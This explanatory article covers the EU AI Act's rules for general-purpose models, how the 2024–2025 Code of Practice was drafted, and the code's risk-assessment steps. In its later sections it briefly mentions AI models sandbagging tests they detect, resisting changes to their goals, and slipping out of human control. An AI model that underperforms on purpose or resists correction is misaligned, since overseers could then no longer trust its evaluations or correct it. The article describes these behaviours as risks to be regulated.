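# The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines as the source of frontier safety rules under the EU AI Act

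## What the AI Act itself requires of the most capable models

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. The Act also sets conditions for other risky uses, such as software that sorts job applications. A shorter part, Chapter V, covers companies that develop large, versatile models like those behind ChatGPT. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the Act contains very little detail on how. Most of that detail is in two documents from July 2025, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose whether to sign, and a set of Commission guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover.

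### The law and the bodies that apply it

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* gives two motives for the Act: existing law left some harms to health, safety and fundamental rights uncovered, and the EU feared that member states would split the single market by each writing their own AI rules. The Act binds the provider of a model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies wherever the company has its headquarters, so a Californian or Chinese developer that sells in the EU has the same duties as a French one.

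The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act and alone enforces its rules on general-purpose AI models, while national authorities supervise most of the rest. The recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, confirm that the Commission alone has this power. Within the Commission, the AI Office handles daily supervision. Two other bodies have a role but cannot give orders to companies. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, advises on the Act, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion when judging whether a code of practice is adequate. A Scientific Panel of independent experts assists the AI Office and can alert the Commission to a model that seems to pose systemic risk.

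### Which models carry the extra duties

The Act distinguishes between models, which are trained networks, and systems, which are products built around them, such as chatbots or coding assistants. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

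Some of these models count as models with systemic risk. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can qualify in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act measures against the most advanced models in existence. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps in a computer. This threshold is a proxy for capability, and the guidelines address how to count towards it. The second way is for the Commission to decide, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

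Systemic risk itself has a definition, in Article 3(65), with several parts that have to hold together:

- The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
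- It can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the model into the many products that others build on it.

These definitions do not identify any specific danger. Systemic risk is defined by high-impact capabilities, which are in turn defined by comparison with other models. The definition of systemic risk covers the interests at stake, such as public health, but does not state how a model might harm them. The Act's recitals give some examples, but recitals impose no duties.

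The Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law that regulates very large online platforms, took the opposite approach. It lists four categories of systemic risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and civic discourse, and harm to minors and public well-being. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that this older law handles systemic risk better. They trace the concept to finance, where a risk is systemic because institutions are connected and one failure sets off others. The AI Act instead locates the source of the risk in the capabilities of single frontier models, and they see no clear reason why large-scale discrimination or manipulation should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it. A smaller model deep inside critical infrastructure could do wide damage and still fall outside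 the definition.

This seems right as a point about the concept, but the narrow definition is useful to a regulator because it confines the heaviest duties to developers at the frontier and gives the Commission a number for identifying them. A list would not fully remove the vagueness either. Scholars have criticised the Digital Services Act for having a list but no core definition. Hacker and colleagues report that critics think this leaves the concept's meaning open to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms. The AI Act has the opposite problem, since it has a core definition but no list.

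### Four duties and what they leave open

Chapter V sets basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model and adds further duties for some. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, tell companies that build on its model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

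Providers of models with systemic risk have additional obligations. They must notify the Commission under Article 52, which also governs how the Commission designates such models. Article 55(1) sets out four central duties, which are to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose AI summarise these obligations in part of one sentence, and the Act's own text is not much longer.

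The duty to evaluate includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly. The Act does not specify which tests to run, how much effort the testers must spend, whether they may all be employees of the provider, or what result should cause alarm. Two companies could test the same model for the same danger, one in an afternoon with a public set of questions and the other over months with outside specialists, and Article 55 gives no way to tell which has done enough.

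The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is the broadest, and the one the Act leaves least specified. The Act does not list the risks every provider must examine, give a method for estimating how likely or severe a harm is, or, most importantly, set a level of risk at which a provider must stop. A developer might find that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that its safeguards block most such requests but not all. The developer has then assessed and mitigated a risk, but whether it may release the model depends on how much remaining risk is acceptable. The Act gives no figure for this and no procedure for arriving at one.

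The Act requires providers of the most capable models to report incidents but doesn't set a fixed number of days for doing so. By contrast, Article 73 gives providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, fifteen days in the ordinary case and less for the most serious events. The Act also requires "adequate" cybersecurity without specifying which attackers the provider should defend against. This matters because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has in effect copied the model, and defences that keep out an ordinary criminal may do little against the intelligence service of a large state.

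| Duty in Article 55(1) | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Which tests, how thorough, and by whom |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risk | Which risks, how to measure them, and when to stop |
| Report serious incidents | How many days the provider has |
| Ensure cybersecurity | Which attackers the defences must withstand |

Open wording of this kind is still law, but a provider can argue that modest efforts meet it, and the Commission can argue after the fact that considerable efforts did not. The statute does little to help a company know in advance whether it complies, so even a reluctant provider has a reason to want something more precise.

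### Why the legislature wrote so little

Part of the answer is that the EU added its rules for general-purpose AI models late in the negotiation. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained none. It sorted AI systems by what people use them for, and a model with no single use fits badly into such a scheme. Smuha recounts that the EU added duties for the providers of these models because generative AI was spreading so fast, especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the chronology at European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member-state governments, adopted its position days later, on 6 December 2022. The European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. They therefore had just under six months to agree on rules for these models while also settling their disputes over the rest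 of a long law.

In the last weeks of the negotiation, France, Germany and Italy reportedly pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on foundation models, then the common term for roughly what the Act calls general-purpose AI models. If so, the outcome looks like a compromise between that position and fuller statutory rules. The duties are binding but short, and Article 56 provides for a code of practice to work them out in detail. Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024, the Council followed on 21 May, and the two signed it on 13 June.

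The division of labour also has a precedent in EU product law, where legislators commonly state what a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. Smuha describes the Act as product safety legislation at heart. The argument for doing this with AI models is that a test that is demanding one year can be trivial the next, and amending a regulation takes a long time. But the precedent fits systemic risk less well. For high-risk systems, the Act has whole articles on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for standards to refine. It has much less on systemic risk, so whoever writes the detail makes choices, such as how much risk is acceptable, that a legislature would ordinarily make itself.

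The Commission cannot add the missing rules to Article 55 by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the Council can block. Article 97, which Parliament and the Council restated in 2026, lists the provisions the Commission can amend this way. They include the compute threshold in Article 51, the criteria for designating models and the contents of the technical documentation, but not Article 55. Article 56 separately lets the Commission impose common rules if no adequate code exists, so the code is the expected route and Commission legislation is the fallback. When Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026, they changed how the Commission assesses codes but left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged.

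### What can fill the gap, and from when

Three instruments can supply the missing detail. The code of practice sets out steps a provider may follow to show that it meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads the Act on scope, including which models count and which company is the provider. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies. A provider that follows one enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities take it to comply unless they show otherwise. A provider that uses none of these instruments must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess under Article 53(4). The instruments differ in legal weight, and the code does not carry the presumption that a standard does.

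The rules arrived in stages, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply, and new models have to comply from release |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can begin to enforce them |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 have to comply as well |

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties applied from August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not use its enforcement powers, such as demanding information or access to a model. Providers were expected to use that year to work with the AI Office. Models released before 2 August 2025 have two years from that date to comply, while those released on or after it had no such grace period.

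The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards for those systems were late, but did not change the dates for general-purpose AI models. The code appeared on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties it was meant to explain began to apply, and the guidelines followed on 18 July.

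## How the code was drafted, September 2024 to July 2025

The AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for getting a code of practice written but does not specify who should write it. The AI Office chose thirteen outside experts rather than the companies that would later sign the code, although companies had written the EU's first code of practice on disinformation in 2018. The experts produced three public drafts and a final text in a little over nine months.

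An opinion article published in Euronews (2024) about a month before the appointments traces this choice to the poor reputation of the disinformation code. Many auditors thought the companies had promised only the minimum in 2018. The Commission later pushed the companies to do better, brought in civil society and made them accept an independent academic as chair. The AI Office used that experience as a model.

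### Who held the pen

Experts had until 25 August 2024 to apply, and the AI Office announced its choices on 30 September (Euronews, 2024). The process opened the same day with an online plenary. Nearly 1,000 people attended, including model developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups and academics, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The plenary then divided into four working groups.

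| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Governance of risk | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

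Groups 2, 3 and 4 covered only models with systemic risk, and their nine chairs and vice-chairs wrote what became the Safety and Security chapter. Samwald is an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and is one of the best-known scientists to warn of extreme risks from AI. Schaake is a Dutch former member of the European Parliament (MEP) who had moved to Stanford University.

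According to the chairs' opening statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office selected the chairs for expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests", and for a balance of gender and geography. Independence therefore meant mainly independence from the companies that the code would cover, not from the Commission, whose AI Office also coordinated the discussions and recorded the results. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs also list "legal advice from the AI Office" among the features of the process. The drafters had to stay within what the Act allows, and the AI Office was advising them on where those limits lay.

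Three MEPs, including Axel Voss of Germany, questioned the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the working group leaders. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* noted in response that the group included researchers from institutions across the world.

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, each drafting round followed the same pattern. The chairs published a draft, the working groups met online, and participants commented in the meetings or in writing afterwards. Developers of general-purpose AI models could also attend separate workshops with the chairs. Member states followed the work through the AI Board, and the chairs reported to a working group of the European Parliament.

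The AI Office received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs decided what went into each draft. The Commission wrote that each one "reflects the views of stakeholders", but the procedure it described included no vote, and a thousand participants with opposed interests could not have agreed on a text. The chairs presented every draft in their own names, and the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page calls the three chapters of the final code "separately authored".

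### Four versions of the safety text

The chairs published the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November 2024, just over six weeks after the opening plenary. It ran to 36 pages, and much of it consisted of open questions. The safety part was nonetheless quite definite about which dangers counted. Signatories would have to treat six things as systemic risks:

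- offensive cyber capabilities
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over autonomous models
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

Providers could add other risks, such as major accidents or mass surveillance, but did not have to.

Some procedures were already specific. Providers would collect evidence of risk at regular points during training, for example at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and would repeat their evaluations at least every six months after release. They would also have to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office or other outside evaluators. The chairs had not settled who would qualify as an evaluator, or when outside testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive. They asked participants which security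 standard should apply.

The first draft also promised key performance indicators, measurable signs that a provider has kept its commitments. The chairs sketched how these might work. A provider that found its model had capability X would need to have mitigations Y in place, guided by indicators Z. The chairs wrote that they had lacked the time to fill in X, Y and Z.

Comments closed on 28 November, and the second draft appeared on 19 December. At about 66 pages, it was nearly twice as long as the first, with nineteen commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. External risk assessment had its own commitment, and the chairs included preliminary examples of indicators. Providers had to assess a selected group of risks in every case, while further risks, including some to infrastructure, public security and fundamental rights, were listed only for additional consideration. According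 to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, a provider then compares its findings on each risk with tiers it has defined in advance.

The chairs warned that a passage might remain from the first draft only because they had not yet reviewed it again, and that they had not had time to make the parts fit together.

According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the third draft was due in the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March 2025. In it, the chairs cut the safety commitments to sixteen and dropped the performance indicators, telling participants not to expect them in the final version either. The chairs "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

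Removing the indicators changed how the code would work. An outsider can check whether a provider has met a numerical indicator, but under a reporting duty the provider explains what it did and the AI Office has to judge whether the explanation is good enough. Reporting suits a fast-moving technology better, since a fixed number can soon be out of date, but the regulator needs enough skilled staff to read the reports critically.

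A sample safety framework for developers offers indirect evidence of the security level in the third draft. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, wrote the sample and appears to have followed that draft. The sample sets minimum security at level 3 on a five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. Level 3 defences should stop criminal groups and rogue employees, but not the most capable states. The sample also requires independent verification for high-stakes decisions. METR (2025) later published a version that draws on the final code and confirmed that an older one was based on the third draft.

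The final text reached the Commission on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. It has ten safety commitments, but each covers several detailed measures, so the lower number does not by itself mean lighter duties. ALLAI is a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, and its president, Catelijne Muller, took part in the drafting. Its *GPAI Code of Practice* reports that the final text kept the requirement for independent external evaluation, with two exceptions. A provider does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one already on the market, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators.

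ALLAI objects that two models with similar designs can carry different risks, depending on who uses them and where. The second exception is easier to defend while few organisations can do outside testing, but it also gives a provider less reason to look hard for a tester. Neither exception appeared in the first draft, in which the chairs left open the conditions for outside testing.

| Version | Safety provisions | Risks every provider must assess | Performance indicators |
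|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | 16 measures | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Promised for later drafts |
| 19 December 2024 | 19 commitments | A selected list, with other risks for consideration | Preliminary examples |
| 11 March 2025 | 16 commitments | A selected list, with rights risks optional | Dropped |
| 10 July 2025 | 10 commitments | Four, plus any others the provider identifies as systemic | None |

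### The dispute over the risk list

During the drafting period, participants argued longest about the third column of this table. Some wanted the compulsory list to focus on catastrophes, such as a biological attack or the loss of control over a model. Others wanted it to give equal weight to violations of fundamental rights, especially discrimination.

The case for focusing the list on catastrophes starts from the Act's condition that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Serious help with a biological weapon plausibly depends on such capabilities, whereas a bank can discriminate with a simple scoring formula. The safety chairs held to this reading throughout, and their closing statement called the condition the core component of the definition. On this view, listing every grave harm would have meant ignoring a condition the legislature had set.

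The chairs gave another reason in the third draft. They accepted that the risks on the optional list were serious but considered them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They meant the Act's rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's privacy law) and the Digital Services Act.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation with an office in Brussels, led part of the opposition. In its submission on the first draft, CDT (2024) argued that even the original entry on discrimination was too narrow. It said that the term "large-scale" could lead providers to neglect small minorities, whom the right against discrimination exists to protect, and that "illegal" was a problem because nobody yet knew how anti-discrimination law applied to general-purpose models. When the third draft made it optional to consider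 such risks, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that existing EU law did not cover the risks these models pose to fundamental rights.

The rights side also had support in the legal text. The same definition mentions fundamental rights, and Recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the legislature thought discrimination could be a systemic risk, experts who moved it to an optional list were arguably overruling the legislature.

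Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, raised a different objection in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft. It argued that providers would spend so much effort on the listed categories that they would have too few resources for better-documented harms. It made that judgement in late 2024, when the evidence on dangerous capabilities was thinner than it is now. Hugging Face also doubted that a provider could handle such harms properly by studying the model alone, without its context of use. This second point is harder to answer and does not favour either camp. It is a reason to worry about how the code treats discrimination, but also a reason to regulate discrimination where people use AI, as the chairs proposed.

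The strength of the chairs' argument depends on whether the other laws address the problem. Suppose a model rates job applicants with foreign names slightly lower, and hundreds of companies build recruitment software on it. The Act's rules on high-risk systems bind the makers of the recruitment software, the privacy law governs the use of personal data, and the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms. None of these clearly requires the model's developer to look for the bias before release, although only the developer could fix it for everybody. CDT seems right that this is a gap, and the gap has since grown because Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules in 2026.

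The legal argument about capabilities is stronger. It is hard to read the word "specific" out of the definition, however unfortunate its effect.

In the final text the chairs removed the division into selected and other risks. Providers must now consider risks to fundamental rights, along with those to public health, safety, public security and society as a whole, when they look for a model's systemic risks. ALLAI had campaigned for this and regards its concern about the list as met. But every provider must still assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, so a provider has to consider it but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

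The compulsory list was thus close to what the catastrophic-risk side wanted, and fundamental rights became part of the search for further risks. Manipulation falls somewhere between the two sides' concerns, because the first draft had linked it to election interference and loss of trust in the media. The automation of AI research, which had been on the November list, was no longer a separate category.

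### Pressure from companies, governments and Parliament

By spring 2025 the code had opponents on several sides. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* reported, as the May date passed, that the large technology companies had run an intense lobbying campaign and that several European associations and NGOs had denounced it. The companies complained mainly that the drafts went further than the Act, for instance on external testing. The US government took a similar position, and its mission to the EU reportedly wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the draft as it stood.

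The chairs had already tried to address part of this in their drafting principles. Measures had to be proportionate to the risk, small companies would get simpler ways to comply, and the AI Office should recognise a cheaper method if it gave equal or better safety. The chairs also stressed that they were writing for a small number of companies. Some changes between drafts favoured the industry, most clearly the removal of the performance indicators. It is uncertain whether lobbying caused this, because the chairs had their own doubts about fixed metrics and had said from the start that details must be easy to update.

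Some legislators pushed in the opposite direction. In March 2025, a group of MEPs who had negotiated the Act reportedly wrote to the Commission to object to the third draft. They argued that a code of practice could not make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, because this would narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed. These MEPs were better placed than most to know what the text was supposed to mean, though some were no doubt also defending their own work.

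Their side got at least part of what it wanted in the final version. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who lead Parliament's group on the Act's implementation, welcomed the finished code as a first step in managing the risks of powerful models. Benifei had been one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act.

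### Privileged access for developers

Civil society groups also complained about the workshops. ALLAI writes that, in the final stages, several closed-door meetings between the chairs and the developers replaced a limited number of open feedback rounds. It concludes that the code relies heavily on existing industry practice. The Framework and Model Report that the code requires resemble documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already introduced voluntarily.

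In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the European Commission defended the workshops on the grounds that developers are the code's main addressees under Article 56. The workshops gave them an opportunity to discuss its content beyond the working groups. The wording of Article 56 supports the Commission's argument, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academia and other industry "may support the process". The Commission also promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants. For the last round, the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream companies, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

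It makes practical sense to talk to developers separately, because they know what testing a frontier model involves, they may not want to discuss it in front of competitors and critics, and a voluntary code that no developer will sign achieves very little. The code also resembles existing company policies partly by design, since it was meant to reflect the state of the art, most of which the companies had produced.

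The timing is harder to defend. Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and the chairs published no further draft before the final text of 10 July. During those three months they cut the commitments from sixteen to ten and rewrote the treatment of fundamental rights, while participants outside the workshops had no published text to comment on. ALLAI and its allies gained from some of these changes, so developers were not the only ones to benefit from the closed phase. But it kept most participants from seeing who had argued for what.

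Short deadlines made this problem worse. *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* (2024), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had warned in the first weeks that with so little time the process would matter as much as the content. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, just under four weeks, including Christmas, on the second, and less than three on the third. A large company can assign staff to such a task at short notice, but a small charity often cannot, so even leaving the workshops aside, an equal right to comment was worth more to some participants than to others.

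### What the chairs said when they finished

The nine safety chairs and vice-chairs published a closing statement with the final text. The statement appears at the start of a copy of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They mentioned difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", and called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. Most of the statement, though, is about what the Commission still had to do.

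They first asked for reviews on a fixed schedule, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier to contest. They had written demanding rules because they intended them for very few companies. If the rules covered many more, the industry's complaint of excessive burden would be stronger.

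The chairs also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the total staff working on the Act to reach 200. They criticised the Commission's recruitment rules and pointed out that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly and paying far more than governments usually do. They praised the staff they had met at the AI Office but said that, because of urgent deadlines, nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. They asked for a foresight unit to do this, and for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers because existing legal protection was too weak.

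The statement is some evidence that the chairs were independent of the Commission in practice, since they would probably not have criticised the AI Office's staffing and its handling of scope on publication day if they had simply written what it wanted. It also supports the point about the missing indicators, because the chairs had replaced numbers with reports and doubted that the AI Office had enough people to judge those reports.

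### Whether experts should have written it

A more basic criticism is that thirteen unelected people wrote the text on questions the legislature had left open. Hacker and colleagues cite a constitutional version of this criticism. The legal scholar Palumbo asks who gains political discretion from vague rules on systemic risk, and how much, and considers the rules' democratic basis weaker than that of comparable rules in finance.

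The criticism is weak as a claim about legal authority. Parliament and the Council decided that a code should supply the detail, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* points out in its reading of Article 56. The experts could not bind anyone, since companies can refuse to sign and the code has little effect unless the Commission and the AI Board find it adequate. Nobody elects the committees of the European standards bodies either, and industry often supplies many of their members. A process with published drafts, a thousand participants and chairs with no financial interest in the outcome looks fairly open by comparison.

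The safeguards were weaker in practice than on paper. The Commission and the AI Board could not easily reject the final text, because the duties were about to apply and companies would have had no agreed way to meet them. Companies' freedom to refuse the code is also limited, because those that refuse must persuade the regulator that their own methods comply. A voluntary text can therefore become the normal reading of the law without any parliament voting on it.

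The criticism is most persuasive on the risk list. Technical experts are the right people to say how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. But whether every company must also examine its model for discrimination is a question about priorities, which expertise in AI does not settle. To their credit, the chairs gave reasons for their answer and changed part of it after protests. But those protests came in letters and consultation replies, which the chairs were free to ignore.

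ALLAI goes further and would rather have no notion of acceptable systemic risk at all. That demand goes too far, since it is difficult to see how any capable model could be released under a zero-risk rule. ALLAI has a better case when it objects that the code lets each provider define its own risk tiers and decide how much risk to accept. Parliament and the Council left the level of acceptable risk to the code, and the chairs, who had nine months and no electoral mandate, left much of that decision to the companies.

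## July 2025: how the code makes a developer decide whether a model is safe enough

The chairs left companies to decide how much systemic risk to accept, but prescribed in some detail how they must reach and defend that decision. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the procedure in the first five of the Safety and Security chapter's ten commitments and in three appendices. The European Commission, which publishes the official text, describes it as a set of "concrete state-of-the-art practices" for managing systemic risk.

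A signatory first writes a company-wide document, the Framework, that sets out its rules for judging risk. For each new model, it then lists the ways the model could cause large-scale harm, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the results with the limits in the Framework. It may go ahead only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and repeat the steps.

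The signatory must complete this cycle before it places a model on the EU market. It must repeat the cycle when something materially undermines its earlier conclusion, such as a serious incident or an upgrade that gives the model new tools. For its most capable models, it must also repeat the cycle at least every six months, with some exceptions. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

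Each step fills in the detail behind a few words of Article 55(1). The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the article's text in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

| Step in the code | Words of Article 55(1) that it fills in |
|---|---|
| Write a Framework (Commitment 1) | "assess and mitigate" in point (b), as a standing company process |
| Identify risks and build scenarios (Commitment 2) | "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" in point (b) |
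| Evaluate the model (Commitment 3) | "perform model evaluation" and "adversarial testing" in point (a) |
| Model, estimate and monitor each risk (Commitment 3) | "assess" in point (b) |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable (Commitment 4) | No express words; implied by "mitigate" |
| Apply safeguards (Commitment 5) | "mitigate" in point (b) |

The chairs listed a legal basis under each commitment. For four of these five, they cited at least one recital alongside Article 55(1). For the commitment on acceptance, they cited only Article 55(1), which sets no point at which a provider may stop reducing risk. Their reading is reasonable, because a duty to reduce risk makes little sense without such a point, but the commitment on acceptance is also where the code adds most to the statute.

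### Writing the Framework

Much of the Framework is a high-level description of how the company assesses and reduces risk. Some of its contents have to be more specific:

- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, with reasons for choosing them
- the safeguards that the company would need at each systemic risk tier
- a forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached
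- the trigger points at which it will run quick tests between full assessments
- the people responsible for managing risk, and any process by which outsiders such as governments influence the decision to proceed

The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies may draw on surveys and estimates they produce together. Each company has to state its assumptions and uncertainties. Forecasts are useful because some safeguards take a long time to build, so a company that expects to pass a tier in spring may have to start work the previous autumn. The AI Office can also check later whether the company predicted the change.

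The trigger points apply while a model is still in training and after it has reached customers. The signatory chooses its own triggers, such as elapsed time, training compute or a new stage of development, and justifies them. The tests at these points can be fully automated and do not have to meet the standards for a full assessment. If the results are worrying, the signatory must investigate further or begin a full cycle.

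A signatory must have its Framework approved internally, or "confirmed", within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least every twelve months after release, it reviews whether the Framework suits the models the signatory expects to have over the following year. It also records and explains any failure to follow its own rules, and plans a remedy if the failure could recur. Every update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why.

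### Finding the risks

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe risk identification under the code as having two tracks, one open-ended and one fixed.

On the open track, the signatory lists possible risks to the interests named in the Act's definition of systemic risk. It has to draw on examples in the first appendix, which include major accidents, damage to infrastructure, breaches of privacy, child sexual abuse material, concentration of power and harm to animals. It then decides which of these risks meet the rest of the definition, considering features such as speed, irreversibility and the ability of a few people to cause disproportionate harm.

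The signatory also examines where each risk could come from, which is how the code interprets the Act's phrase "including their sources". The appendix lists fourteen capabilities, ten propensities, and thirteen affordances and other factors. A capability is something a model can do, such as planning over a long period or automating AI research. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as resisting changes to its goals or showing discriminatory bias. An affordance is something its surroundings provide, such as access to software tools or a power grid.

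On the fixed track, every signatory must analyse four specified risks, whatever it found on the open one:

| Specified risk | What the signatory has to consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes such an attack or accident significantly easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | Whether humans could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
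| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model enables strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

For weapons and cyberattacks, the chairs included help for both beginners and experts. A model that teaches a novice to break into a poorly defended network can therefore matter as much as one that lets a skilled team attack a hundred networks at once. A company cannot drop any of the four risks just because its model seems harmless.

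The signatory then writes scenarios that describe how a risk might become real. One for cyber offence might describe a criminal group that uses the model to get into hospital networks and lock patient records. The code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be appropriate. The scenarios strongly affect later steps, because the signatory has to test its model with the skills of the attackers it has described.

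### Testing the model and estimating the harm

The signatory starts its analysis with information that does not depend on the model, such as scientific literature, incident databases, the abilities of competing models and interviews with experts or affected people. It uses this information to design its evaluations. The methods named in the code include sets of questions, red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave), and human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, so that evaluators can find unexpected behaviour.

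The third appendix requires the results of this work to be accurate within the test, informative about the world outside it, and reproducible by others. For example, a company can show that a result is accurate by using large samples, repeating the test under different conditions, or proving that the answers were not in the model's training data.

Evaluators must also try to bring out the model's full abilities, which the code calls elicitation. A model may do badly on a test simply because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little computing time. It may also underperform because it has detected the test, which researchers call sandbagging. The signatory has to use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce both problems, and at a minimum it has to do two things:

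- match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model in its scenarios
- match the setting in which it expects customers to use the model, including the software tools the model will have

Under the second requirement, a company that plans to sell its model as a coding agent cannot test it only as a chatbot. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that evaluators have to see how the model behaves when it takes a series of actions towards a goal. The first requirement is strict only if the scenarios are realistic. A company whose scenarios involve amateur hackers only has to match amateurs, which is much easier and less expensive than matching a professional criminal group. The AI Office should therefore review the scenarios before the test results.

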